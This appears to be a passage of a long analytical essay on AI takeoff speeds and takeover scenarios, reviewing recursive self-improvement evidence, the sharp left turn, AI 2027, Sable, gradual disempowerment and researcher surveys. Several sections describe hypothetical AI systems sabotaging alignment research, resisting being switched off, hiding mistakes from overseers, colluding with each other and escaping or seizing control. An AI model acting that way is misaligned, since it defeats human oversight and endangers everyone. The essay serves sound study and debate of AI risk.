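The loop sustains itself only in the last case, which combines the highest estimate of each input. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues thought the gain per point had been rising, so the latest models could be closer to the threshold than the average suggests. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) describes the calibration as "very loose" and says a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

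They also point out that people use "recursive self-improvement" for different things. Some mean any feedback from AI to AI research, some mean feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others mean AI research done without humans. The first is clearly happening, but claims about the other two need much stronger evidence.

### The laboratories' own figures

Most of the evidence on automated research comes from the companies that sell the AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power going to internal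 coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share was at most 1% at the start.

Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced an OpenAI chart showing how much the company's researchers spend on coding agents. The median researcher's spending rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. Willison's best guess was that the steep rise from late July began when staff got access to the model that later became GPT-6 Astra.

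All of these figures are self-reported, and most measure activity. Producing eight times as much code doesn't mean making eight times as much progress, and heavy spending on agents shows that researchers find them useful, but not how much faster the software improves. The comparison of research decisions is more relevant to the loop, because choosing what to try next is one of the tasks that might otherwise have to stay with humans, though making a better choice 64% of the time is a moderate advantage.

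In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) examine the sceptical view that AI agents find only the easy improvements. They compare an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps someone pick apples. A robot that can reach only the lower branches may clear them very quickly, but a thousand such robots won't reach any higher. If agents are limited in the same way, early gains from automated research could look impressive but soon run out.

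METR tested AI agents on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times as fast. Human contributors needed roughly 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each further 1% improvement. METR gave six AI models a version that people had already improved many times and let each spend up to $10,000, but the models made only small contributions.

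The test is stronger evidence than a count of lines of code because it measured an improvement in training. The result fits the apple-picking view, since people had already found the easy improvements. But METR published the test in July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out, and one small contest can't show what a large laboratory's agents achieve on its own models.

The loop could also speed up only some kinds of AI ability. Cunningham and colleagues think the first acceleration would probably be in tasks whose results a computer can check, such as optimising code. Suppose a training method has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step ends up using almost no computing power, training becomes only about twice as efficient, and progress stalls until AI can improve the other step too.

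Such a narrow acceleration might have little effect on world output, so people waiting for Christiano's four-year doubling could miss it. It might still matter for a takeover, because an AI could become very good at breaking into computers, where results are easy to check, while remaining mediocre at most paid work.

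## Failure stories that do not follow takeoff speed

Continuous growth might also end in a sudden takeover, because AI that speeds up its own research could leave everyone else behind while staying on its growth trend. However long takeoff lasts, people might gradually lose control even if every AI system does what its operator asks. Several well-known stories describe such futures, and in each, the catastrophe depends on a different assumption.

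A fast takeoff and a sudden jump in AI's abilities are dangerous for different reasons. According to *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a fast takeoff gives society too little time to respond to new abilities, while a jump can take AI beyond what existing safety measures can handle in one step. Many developers hope to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. This plan might work in a fast takeoff if the steps between generations are small, but one large jump could make it fail even after decades of slow progress.

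### One winner on a smooth curve

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's slogan that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". He still thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project, or a single AI, would become able to take over the world.

His evidence came from military history. He borrowed the Elo scale from chess, where a player 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time, and guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have been about 400 points ahead of the entire world of 1910. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He concluded that a 30-year lead would have been enough to conquer the world during the industrial era. If progress became 10 times faster, a three-year lead should be enough, and if it became 100 times faster, a lead of about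 four months should be.

In Kokotajlo's story, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff. They keep using everyone else's published discoveries but stop publishing their own. Investors can support them for years, as Google's parent company supported DeepMind, which had never made a profit at the time. Spies don't become 10 to 100 times better at their work just because research speeds up. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. Leaks cut the leader's advantage from a year to six months, which Kokotajlo thought might still be enough.

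But by his own conversion, six months would be worth only 5 to 50 years of industrial-era progress, not the 15 to 150 he wrote. Six months reaches the 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, so the story works only at speeds in the upper part of his range.

Christiano objected that a secretive project still needs chips, energy and equipment from the rest of the economy. Companies that sold their technology could buy more of these and would grow much faster. In such a boom, a backer rich enough to fund a secret project one year might be too poor to keep up the next. Kokotajlo acknowledged that this was a strong objection for private companies, but suggested that a government could fund a secret project by taxing the whole economy, so its budget would grow with the economy.

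His later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* withdrew the main argument, because a lead measured in time shrinks as research speeds up. He now thought that keeping a three-year lead throughout a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. But he kept two other routes to a single winner. One corporation might be doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, which he thought would probably be enough to win. A corporation might also take over a government from the inside, through lobbying and activism. He usually imagined the corporation as already controlled by its own AI systems.

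The second route needs a much smaller technological lead. In their notes on the story, Clarke and Martin mention Hitler, who had almost no resources in 1920 but controlled much of Europe twenty years later because he had gained control of a state that already had an army. So the corrected story still needs a fast takeoff for a modest lead to matter, but it now depends mostly on the assumption that research is concentrated or a government is captured.

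### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI predicted that AI's good behaviour will break down abruptly. He expects a team to eventually build an AI whose skills work well far outside the situations it trained in, but whose alignment doesn't carry over in the same way. This AI would master subjects such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and become a threat to the whole world more or less by itself. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn".

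His main comparison is with human evolution. Natural selection gave apes hunger and sexual desire because these usually helped them pass on their genes. When their descendants became clever enough to understand reproduction, they invented condoms rather than trying to have as many children as possible. They also used their intelligence to solve problems that had played no part in its evolution, including how to land on the Moon.

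Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in games and simulations. It trains them to let certain characters switch them off, to avoid stripping the landscape bare in Minecraft and to answer moral questions correctly. The training works, and the staff decide that alignment was easy. Then one system takes the left turn. Its training against wishful thinking still works in new situations, but its training to accept being switched off fails, because accurate beliefs and staying switched on both help with nearly everything.

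So he expects many kinds of training to push AI towards the same ways of reasoning, whatever its goal. He sees no equally strong force pushing its goal towards the one its developers intended. One commenter asked why an AI would learn to pursue goals consistently as soon as it learned to do excellent science. The commenter compared this assumption to reasoning that, because matter and energy are equivalent, a society that harnesses huge amounts of energy will soon create huge amounts of matter. The two are linked, but in practice it is extremely hard to turn energy into matter.

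Soares says the sharp left turn doesn't require recursive self-improvement, since humans far outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. He does write of capabilities that "leap forward", which sounds like a jump, but a weaker version of the story doesn't need one. *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Vika, Varma and colleagues, 2022) divides the story into three main claims: capabilities will extend to many new domains, alignment methods that worked before will fail during this transition, and humans won't be able to prevent or correct it. It treats a sudden transition as optional. People might fail to intervene because everything happens too fast, or because they notice the problem but can't solve it in time.

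Vika and colleagues also described how gradual improvement could lead to a sudden transition. An AI might get better at many skills but be unable to use them together until it gains one it lacks. For example, it might not yet understand that it is an AI in training, or what its situation allows it to do.

Suppose a plan needs five skills, and the AI has a 90% chance of getting each of four right but only a 5% chance with the fifth. Its chance of completing the plan is 0.9⁴ × 0.05, or about 3%. If the fifth skill also reaches 90%, that chance rises to 59%. The AI's average score across the five skills has risen from 73% to 90%, but it is 18 times as likely to complete the plan. An index that averages many skills could show little of this change.

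In June 2022, the researcher Jan Kulveit argued that disagreements about continuity lie behind many disputes over AI safety, including ones that seem to have nothing to do with takeoff. He was responding to a list of dangers that Yudkowsky had just published, but the argument applies equally to Soares. Kulveit distinguished a true cliff from a very steep slope. On a slope, some systems will be fairly general but not fully so, and some will try to deceive people but do it badly. Developers could keep testing for deception, then slow down or stop when the results start to change quickly. They would have more than one attempt at alignment, and they could use systems they understood to help with stronger ones.

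A commenter asked whether a continuous takeoff would make any practical difference if an AI went from a preschool child's level to superintelligence in 24 hours. Kulveit thought it would, because the developers would still be choosing whether to continue training past human level, and earlier accidents might have led them to add checks that could stop the training in time. The commenter expected the real passage to take a year or two, which he thought people would mostly waste, whereas 30 years would be "a different game". By the end of the exchange, both accepted a continuous curve but still disagreed about whether people would use the time it gave them.

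Soares's evolutionary example is also weak evidence for a single winner. As another commenter pointed out, it was a whole species that outcompeted the rest of the animal kingdom, over many generations, rather than an individual ape. On this reading, the example suggests that AI systems might collectively overtake humanity, which could also happen in a gradual-failure story.

*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the debate, sets Soares's claim against the opposite one, that alignment carries over to new situations better than capabilities do. The review partly reconciles them by asking how much the AI acts and learns without supervision. If humans understand everything it learns and correct its goals at every step, the turn needn't happen. A commenter on the review argued that smooth progress should make people more optimistic, because developers gain experience with each generation,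 but added that self-improvement without humans involved could defeat this argument. The review's author replied with a deliberately uncharitable paraphrase of the commenter's reasoning, that there would never be a left turn because there hadn't been one yet.

Soares expects current AI to do well on tests of moral judgement and doesn't count this as evidence against his view. He admitted that this is awkward, because people who doubt him now may see little to change their minds until it is too late. He said that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. If AI systems became increasingly general and their good behaviour carried over each time, that should also count against his story, even if it couldn't disprove it.

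### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a takeover month by month. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they wrote it because many people talked about "some sort of AI takeover" but few had worked through what it would look like. A concrete story gives critics particular steps to dispute.

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to do AI research. By mid-2027, according to a forum summary, the agents have automated most of the company's research and made progress ten times as fast. They then produce Agent-4, an AI researcher better than any human. The important algorithmic breakthroughs come from the growing amount of automated research, and each agent builds on the last.

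Agent-4 is misaligned, and OpenBrain's staff find signs that it has been sabotaging their alignment research. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using it, with a Chinese competitor only about two months behind. At ten times the usual pace, two months is worth 20 months of ordinary progress, so stopping seems to risk a large lead.

In one of the story's two endings, the committee continues. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 and becomes a trusted adviser to the government. People give the successor control of factories and weapons. It makes a secret deal with the misaligned Chinese AI, and in 2030 an AI the two have designed together kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, the committee slows down, brings in outside researchers, discovers what Agent-4 has been doing and replaces it with systems that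 people can understand. A small group of humans stays in control.

Both endings share the same history until autumn 2027, and takeoff is extremely fast by most people's standards in both. They diverge because of a decision made under competitive pressure. The sudden takeover also contains a gradual-failure story, since people spend more than two years handing over power before the attack. The presence of two AI systems of comparable strength doesn't prevent the takeover, because they cooperate with each other instead of with humans.

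The story in *AI 2027* requires fast progress but not a jump. If research sped up only twofold, two months of work by a competitor would equal only four months of ordinary progress, and the committee could investigate for much longer without falling behind. The story therefore depends heavily on the automated research loop and on the assumption that rivals would rather take a visible risk than fall behind.

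*AI 2027* also has only a few leading projects, but fast growth doesn't guarantee this. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a different scenario from AI Futures Project, opens with a four-way race that includes three dominant American companies. In stories like these, the outcome may depend on the deals the AI systems make with each other.

Thomas Larsen, another co-author of *AI 2027*, has come to dislike the distinction between fast and slow takeoff. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, he calls Christiano's four-year test arbitrary and complains that people attach unstated assumptions to the word "slow", such as that the public will have recognized the danger or that alignment will be easier. *AI 2027* supports his complaint, since OpenBrain's leaders get a warning even though takeoff is fast, and in one ending they ignore it.

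### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow modern AI through training without understanding the result, so a superintelligent AI would end up with strange goals that nobody chose. It would be able to defeat humanity and would have reason to. They add that researchers can test their alignment methods only on AI too weak to kill everyone, but the methods have to work the first time they are used on AI strong enough to do it.

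The book illustrates this with a fictional AI called Sable. Its makers have a new technique that lets it think in parallel on a huge number of chips, and they leave it working on famous mathematics problems overnight. That night it becomes capable of planning its escape. In his review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander thought the technique was too convenient. It moved the story from many AI systems improving over years to one system that becomes dangerous at a particular moment, when the dispute was about which of these to expect.

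Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk*, made a broader criticism in *More Was Possible* (2025), her review of the book for the magazine. She found that it barely defended an intelligence explosion, though Yudkowsky's older case for doom had relied heavily on one. Without an explosion, researchers might study many increasingly powerful systems and learn from their mistakes. In her view, they would be limited to one attempt only if AI changed very quickly from something they could safely study to something that could defeat them.

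The philosopher William MacAskill also thought the argument assumed, without justification, a sudden, large leap in ability. If progress is more continuous, people can use each generation of AI systems to help align the next, only slightly stronger one. He added that an AI can be imperfectly aligned without wanting to take over, particularly if a failed attempt would leave it much worse off.

Max Harms of MIRI answered Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He argued that a fast takeoff makes the danger worse but isn't a premise of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his view, however smoothly AI improves, there will be a first time that it could take over, and researchers' methods have to work at that point. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, gave MacAskill a similar answer.

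Harms is right that a critical moment can occur on a smooth curve, as in the earlier arithmetic of the treacherous turn. But how likely researchers are to fail at that moment depends on how much the first dangerous system differs from the last one they could study.

Suppose there are 20 generations of AI between a safe system and superintelligence, and each has a 5% chance of losing its predecessor's alignment. The chance that alignment is preserved through all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If testers catch and repair four failures out of five, the risk per generation falls to 1%, and the chance of preserving alignment throughout rises to about 82%. A single jump to superintelligence would remove most of those opportunities to test and repair.

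MIRI would reply that testing fails when it matters most, because the AI learns to hide its goals, and that the companies understand too little to make real repairs. Gradual progress helps much less if testers catch nothing in the last few generations. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore don't need a sudden jump if they can show that researchers won't learn enough about alignment from weaker systems. Collier and MacAskill have a strong case that the book needs more support on this point to justify its confidence in its title's claim. The Sable story doesn't provide that support, because it assumes the kind of overnight change that Collier and MacAskill wanted Yudkowsky and Soares to defend.

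### Losing control to obedient AI

Kulveit warned in 2022 that continuity wouldn't solve everything. He imagined a world in which people align each AI system almost perfectly and still end up powerless, with no idea what is happening around them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) develops this into a full argument. Its story doesn't require any AI to seek power against its operators' wishes.

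Economies, cultures and states have mostly served people so far, partly because they needed the cooperation of workers, customers, soldiers and voters, who could withdraw it. If AI can do what these people do, institutions can carry on without them, and the people lose their influence over the institutions.

In the economy, a company that replaces staff with cheaper AI gains an advantage over one that doesn't. Wages fall as a share of income, so people who live on wages can buy a smaller share of what the economy produces. Businesses sell more to other highly automated businesses and have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Owners of capital keep their influence longer, but they too may delegate decisions to AI, because investors who decide for themselves earn less.

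Culture changes because AI can write the news, make films and keep people company. Until now, ideas have needed human minds to spread, which has put some limit on how much they could harm the people who held them. AI systems can invent and pass on ideas much faster, and the ideas that spread best may be those that hold attention or suit an automated economy. People might then come to approve of losing control, or at least stop caring about it.

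States have needed their citizens for taxes, administration and defence. The paper compares an automated state to one that lives on oil revenue and therefore depends less on its people. If wages supply 60% of a government's revenue, a strike by half the workforce puts 30% of its revenue at risk. If they supply 5%, the same strike puts 2.5% at risk. A government with automated police also has less reason to worry that officers will refuse an order to break up protests.

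Problems in one of these areas could make the others harder to fix. Rich automated companies can lobby the state for looser rules, a state that gets its revenue from them has reason to agree, and AI-made media can persuade voters that the arrangement is good for them. This story closely resembles Critch's Production Web, in which competing companies eventually use up what people need to live. But Critch's companies pursue production for its own sake, while the AI systems in *Gradual Disempowerment* may be faithfully serving people and organisations who are all trying not to fall behind.

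### Would aligned AI warn people in time?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that this failure was plausible if developers had a cheap way to make each AI follow its designers' intentions. People could then ask their AI advisers whether they were losing power and what to do about it. Investors could have AI managers that acted in their interests, and voters could learn which policies would protect them. Superhuman advisers would presumably notice a danger that human authors had already described in a paper.

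The usual reply is that a loyal adviser serves a particular client. If a company's director asks whether to keep humans in charge of buying and hiring, an honest AI might answer that everyone would be better off if all companies kept humans in charge, but that this company will lose its customers if it is the only one. The director then understands the problem but still has the same reason to automate. An AI that serves a government might also help it stay in power against its citizens' wishes.

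This reply has limits, because aligned AI could also help people make agreements by drafting a treaty, checking whether the signatories comply and working out how to compensate the losers. Greenblatt's objection is therefore strong while people still have votes and property and can enforce a bargain, but weaker if they ask for help only after an automated economy no longer needs their cooperation.

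There is some evidence on whether people would want such warnings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but conversations with the potential for such distortion had become more common over time. Users also rated these conversations more favorably than others.

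The last result is a problem for anyone relying on users to choose the adviser that best protects their judgement. Companies that train AI on user approval might unintentionally make the problem worse. But the study measured the potential for harm in individual chats, and a person can take bad advice about a relationship without losing any political power. The study gives some support to one step of the argument about culture but provides little evidence about the economy or the state.

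### Would a fast takeoff get there first?

Another objection is that gradual disempowerment may not have time to happen. Firms take years to reorganise, and cultures usually take longer to change. If AI goes from human level to superintelligence in a few months, a misaligned system could seize control before most people lose their jobs. Christiano expected force to follow quickly even in his own gradual story, and Shulman doubted that the world could stay half out of control for long.

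This objection is strong if the superintelligence is misaligned. But if it is aligned with its operators, a fast takeoff would give companies and governments better replacements for people sooner. They would still have the same incentives to use them, and elections and courts would have less time to respond. "Gradual" in the title describes a loss of control through many small steps, which could follow one another quickly. The story could therefore happen at different takeoff speeds, but only if developers had first avoided a takeover by misaligned AI.

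Delegation can also make such a takeover easier, because an AI that already runs factories and weapons needs less ability to seize the rest. *Gradual Disempowerment* and *AI 2027* could therefore describe successive stages of the same catastrophe.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two types of AI existential risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) distinguished decisive from accumulative risks, a distinction that doesn't depend on takeoff speed. A decisive risk is an abrupt, catastrophic event, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI. An accumulative risk builds up from many smaller harms that weaken society until it can't recover from a shock. Her example combines manipulation, insecure computer systems, mass surveillance, lost trust, economic disruption and violations of people's rights. None of these would destroy civilisation alone, but each makes it harder to deal with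 the others.

An accumulative catastrophe can still end suddenly. Suppose a society starts with 100 units of resilience, and each year it loses 10 to new harms and recovers 8. After 30 years it has 40 units left, so a crisis that removes 40 would leave it with none, whereas the same crisis at the start would have left it with 60. Someone who studied only the final crisis might blame it for the collapse and overlook the decades of decline that came before.

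Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk covers more than *Gradual Disempowerment* does. Criminals could cause much of the damage using AI with ordinary abilities, and people might be fully in control of their AI systems and society could still break down. This breadth makes the idea harder to test. Societies have survived long periods of propaganda, crime and economic disruption, so her argument needs evidence that AI makes these harms reinforce each other faster than institutions can repair the damage. Better AI could also strengthen cyberdefence and help people find reliable information.

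The table shows what each story needs from the growth curve and which assumption does most of the work instead.

| Story | Needs a jump? | Needs high speed? | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's soft takeoff, as corrected | No | Yes | One project does much of the research, or captures a government |
| Soares's sharp left turn | Not in its weaker version | Only relative to alignment research | Skills carry over to new situations, but good behaviour doesn't |
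| *AI 2027* | No | Yes | Automated research speeds itself up, and rivalry discourages stopping |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Disputed | No, according to its defenders | Lessons from weaker AI don't prepare researchers for the first AI that could win |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | No | No | Institutions stop needing people, who can't agree to prevent it |
| Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk | No | No | Harms build up faster than society recovers |

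## Which stories researchers found probable, and who changed their mind

The best evidence on which of these stories researchers believed is Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). In August 2020, they sent the survey to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied. The 135 included people at organisations such as MIRI, Open Philanthropy and AI Impacts, and some independent researchers.

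Earlier surveys had mostly asked how likely a catastrophe was. Müller and Bostrom, for example, questioned 550 people between 2012 and 2014. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Alexander's article about the new survey, philosophers of AI and people in similarly speculative fields put the chance at about 20%, and technical researchers at about 7%. Clarke and colleagues instead told people to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Respondents then divided the probability among five scenarios and "other". The table combines the two scenarios in which people deliberately cause the harm.

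| Scenario | Description in the survey, shortened | Mean share |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world | 16% |
| *What failure looks like*, Part II | Many AIs, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough | 16% |
| *What failure looks like*, Part I | AIs pursue easily measured goals, and people permanently lose some influence over the future | 18% |
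| War or misuse | People cause the catastrophe, in a war made worse by AI or by misusing AI | 26% |
| Other | Anything else | 25% |

Clarke and Martin quoted these averages from a draft of the full paper, and the figures add up to 101% because of rounding. The three AI takeover scenarios together account for about half of the total. Their true share is probably a little higher, since some of the "other" answers described variations on them. The classic sudden takeover averaged no higher than either part of Christiano's story, even though researchers had spent far longer examining the classic scenario and Christiano's story was only a year old.

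Respondents disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. A quarter of them gave "Superintelligence" 5% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent, and 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. The typical answer for "Superintelligence" was 13 percentage points from the mean. That is roughly halfway between full agreement and complete polarisation, since the distance would be about 28 points if respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different scenario. Most respondents also weren't confident in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

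The survey defined an AI catastrophe loosely, as any catastrophe that different decisions about AI would have prevented. One reader noticed that this technically includes a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AI could have stopped, had one been built. Clarke and colleagues agreed that they should have made the instructions clearer, though they doubted that many respondents had thought of such cases.

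### Whether beliefs about takeoff guided the choice

The published results don't link anyone's choice of story to their view of takeoff, and readers can't infer that view from the wording of the scenarios. The "Superintelligence" scenario includes the word "quickly", but the description of Part II doesn't mention how fast AI improves, so someone who expected a very fast takeoff with many competing systems could have chosen Part II. To find a link, researchers would have to ask the same people about takeoff and compare the answers. It would be even better to ask each person how their answers would change if they learned that growth would be continuous, because two beliefs can go together without one causing the other.

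Weak correlations between people's ratings of different scenarios, which Clarke and colleagues reported in reply to a reader's question, are some indirect evidence that takeoff speed did not decide most answers. If it had, people who expected gradual growth should have rated both parts of *What failure looks like* highly and people who expected a jump should have rated both low, so the two ratings would have been strongly correlated. But Clarke and colleagues had asked people to skip any scenario they had considered for less than an hour, and thought the correlations might otherwise have been stronger.

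The survey also found that 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues warned that these respondents had not necessarily come to think a fast takeoff less likely. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 4% chance of a sudden takeover and a 4% chance of all other AI catastrophes combined, so that sudden takeover makes up half of the risk. If they later read about war, misuse and gradual failure and raise the second figure to 12%, the share of sudden takeover falls to a quarter. That would put them in the 69%, even though they still think a sudden takeover has a 4% chance.

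By 2019, people had more arguments to choose from. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), Ngo counted at least six among the people at a single conference, and thought a person could accept any one of them while rejecting the others. A few months later, Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) traced how the arguments had changed. In his reading of Bostrom's book, a jump in capability supports the claims that one system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, that researchers can't solve alignment by trial and error, and that the AI is likely to turn on its makers without warning. Christiano and Grace had dropped the assumption of a jump but still saw misalignment as the source of the danger. Others worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition eroding human values, none of which needs a jump.

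This is good evidence that one story depended on the jump and that people who wrote the later stories knew they weren't relying on it. It's weaker evidence about why everyone else believed what they did. Adamczewski said it wasn't always clear which argument motivated people. He described some who worked on AI because they thought a jump probable, some whose reasons had nothing to do with a jump, and some who would prepare for a jump however unlikely it was, because they saw no other way to affect the distant future. A commenter thought he had left out a large group, who considered a jump less likely than not but still likely enough to prepare for, and who might switch to something else if the odds fell further.

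For that last group, takeoff speed is a crux for what to work on, but their work doesn't show what they expected to happen. The Global Priorities Project, a research group, advised people to push for a slow takeoff but direct most of their present safety research at a fast one, because less work would be done overall in that case and each extra piece would matter more. A researcher who followed this advice would work mostly on sudden takeover while hoping for, and perhaps expecting, something slower.

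The mix of arguments can also change without anyone changing their mind. Another of Adamczewski's readers suggested that people who feared misuse had always existed but had only recently joined the community. If everyone in a community of 20 fears a sudden takeover and 80 newcomers fear something else, the share who fear a sudden takeover drops from 100% to 20%, though the original 20 still believe the same thing. The arrival of newcomers can't explain the 69% who reported changes in their own views, but it could explain much of the change in what people wrote.

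There is some direct evidence that people connected takeoff speed with danger. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote a report on power-seeking AI, said he had met people who assumed the risk required conditions such as a very fast takeoff. He wrote parts of the report to answer the idea that everything would be fine without a brain-in-a-box scenario. Rohin Shah, summarising Adamczewski's article for his newsletter, also thought people would probably handle misalignment if growth was continuous. But he based this on a general faith that people deal with problems, and said he had no detailed account of how they would. A badly aligned system might be hard to repair even after everyone had noticed the fault, and companies might keep using it because it was "aligned enough" to be useful.

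### How "slow" came to mean a few years

The meaning of "slow" takeoff has changed over time, and anyone tracing changes of mind has to allow for that. Bostrom used the word only for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries. Christiano wrote in 2018 that AI strong enough to produce 50% economic growth would come before AI strong enough for 100% growth, and that the gap was likely to be "years rather than months or decades". He called this slow because he was arguing against a much faster takeoff. Davidson's median of about three years, with superintelligence up to a year later, was also called slow.

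Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also uses the term. He usually says only "slow takeoff" and probably means one that is continuous as well, according to *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. Because "slow takeoff" has more than one meaning, a person could have switched from expecting Bostrom's version, which takes decades, to expecting Christiano's, which takes years, without appearing to change their mind.

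In 2023 Alexander described his article on Davidson's report as penance for having called such forecasts slow. He claimed that a slow takeoff is necessarily faster than a fast one, because on his graph the smooth curve lies above the sudden one at every point. In a footnote he wondered whether that was only because of where he had drawn the sudden jump. A commenter on a similar graph made the same objection more sharply, pointing out that such graphs have both curves reach superintelligence at about the same date, but people who expect a smooth takeoff often expect that date to be later.

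Eight years after Christiano's essay, people still disagreed about how to apply the word "takeoff". In one forum discussion, a reader argued that takeoff in Christiano's sense hadn't begun, since AI had barely affected world output, so there had been little chance to learn whether it would be slow. Another thought it had begun, but in a form nobody had modelled, with AI that was better than most people at some things and poor at others. The first reader replied that if takeoff was already under way, or only a year or two off, it was starting in a world that AI had hardly transformed, and Christiano would have called that a fast takeoff.

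On this argument, AI progress that arrives sooner than expected can turn a slow takeoff into a fast one without any jump in capabilities, because weaker AI would have less time to spread through the economy before stronger AI arrives.

### Speed and story, person by person

In April 2022, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* that he had been mostly persuaded of slow takeoff some time before, but had kept picturing the arrival of advanced AI as if it would be fast. He noticed the mismatch only a few days before he wrote the post.

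Shlegeris changed his view of what safety researchers should do. In a fast takeoff, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it is now, so people who already worry about it have to do most of the alignment research themselves. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems go wrong first and companies assign many people to work on the faults, so safety researchers should try to predict what those people will neglect. Shlegeris came to think that developers would use simple versions of some well-known proposals anyway, such as having AI systems help evaluate other AI systems.

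His account is evidence against a strong version of the thesis. If a specialist can accept slow takeoff and still picture a fast one, then changing one's beliefs about speed doesn't automatically change one's beliefs about what will happen. The change he reported was about which research to do, and he didn't say that he had begun to expect a different catastrophe.

In 2019, Christiano tied his story to speed when he wrote that a fast enough takeoff would look more like the stereotype of a sudden takeover. His *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) shows how little of his worry depended on speed. He still expected gradual progress, but he agreed with Yudkowsky that AI had a good chance of "deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity", and thought this much more likely than people destroying themselves with some other technology. He also agreed that dangerous systems could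 come soon, perhaps without any alarm that everyone recognised, and that the world might respond in a completely useless way even if everyone saw the risk.

This sounds much more violent than Part I of *What failure looks like*, in which people mainly lose influence to systems that chase measurable goals. But Christiano had told Shulman in 2019 that he expected force to follow, so most of the difference is probably in how plainly he put it. He also told a reader of his debate with Yudkowsky that he was predicting that performance would grow fairly smoothly, not that the risk would emerge gradually.

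In his talk on misalignment and takeover, Christiano described the route to catastrophe he thought most likely. In this scenario, AI systems already run factories, trade on the markets, write most code and would fight any war. People rely on AI to watch other AI because nothing else is quick enough. Then many systems turn against people at about the same time. He thought one AI outwitting everybody was possible but less likely. When someone in the audience objected to a step, he said you could remove almost any single part of the story and some risk would remain.

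In the talk, Christiano also said he didn't know what training would teach an AI that was penalised for hiding a mistake. If it disabled a server to hide the mistake and people found out and penalised it, it might learn to stop doing such things, or to make sure that nobody could ever find out and penalise it. This uncertainty doesn't depend on takeoff speed. Christiano expected clear experimental evidence beforehand if the problem was real.

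He may have changed his mind more about takeoff speed than about which story is probable. A reader of the 2022 post understood him to give a 15% chance of a singularity (roughly, runaway technological change) by 2030. The reader predicted that if he raised this to 50%, he would also expect a faster takeoff, less competent governments and more power concentrated in one project. If he kept to his plan to raise his probability of a hard takeoff to 50% after an AI won Olympiad gold, he now thinks there is about an even chance that takeoff won't be the kind his preferred story assumes.

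Yudkowsky still predicts the same outcome, but his argument for it has come to depend less on speed. In 2008 he argued that the rise to superintelligence would take weeks or hours, and by 2021 he was telling Christiano that a slower path would make no difference. Defenders of the book he published with Soares in 2025 say that it doesn't assume a fast takeoff. He may still expect one but have found that he could make his argument without it.

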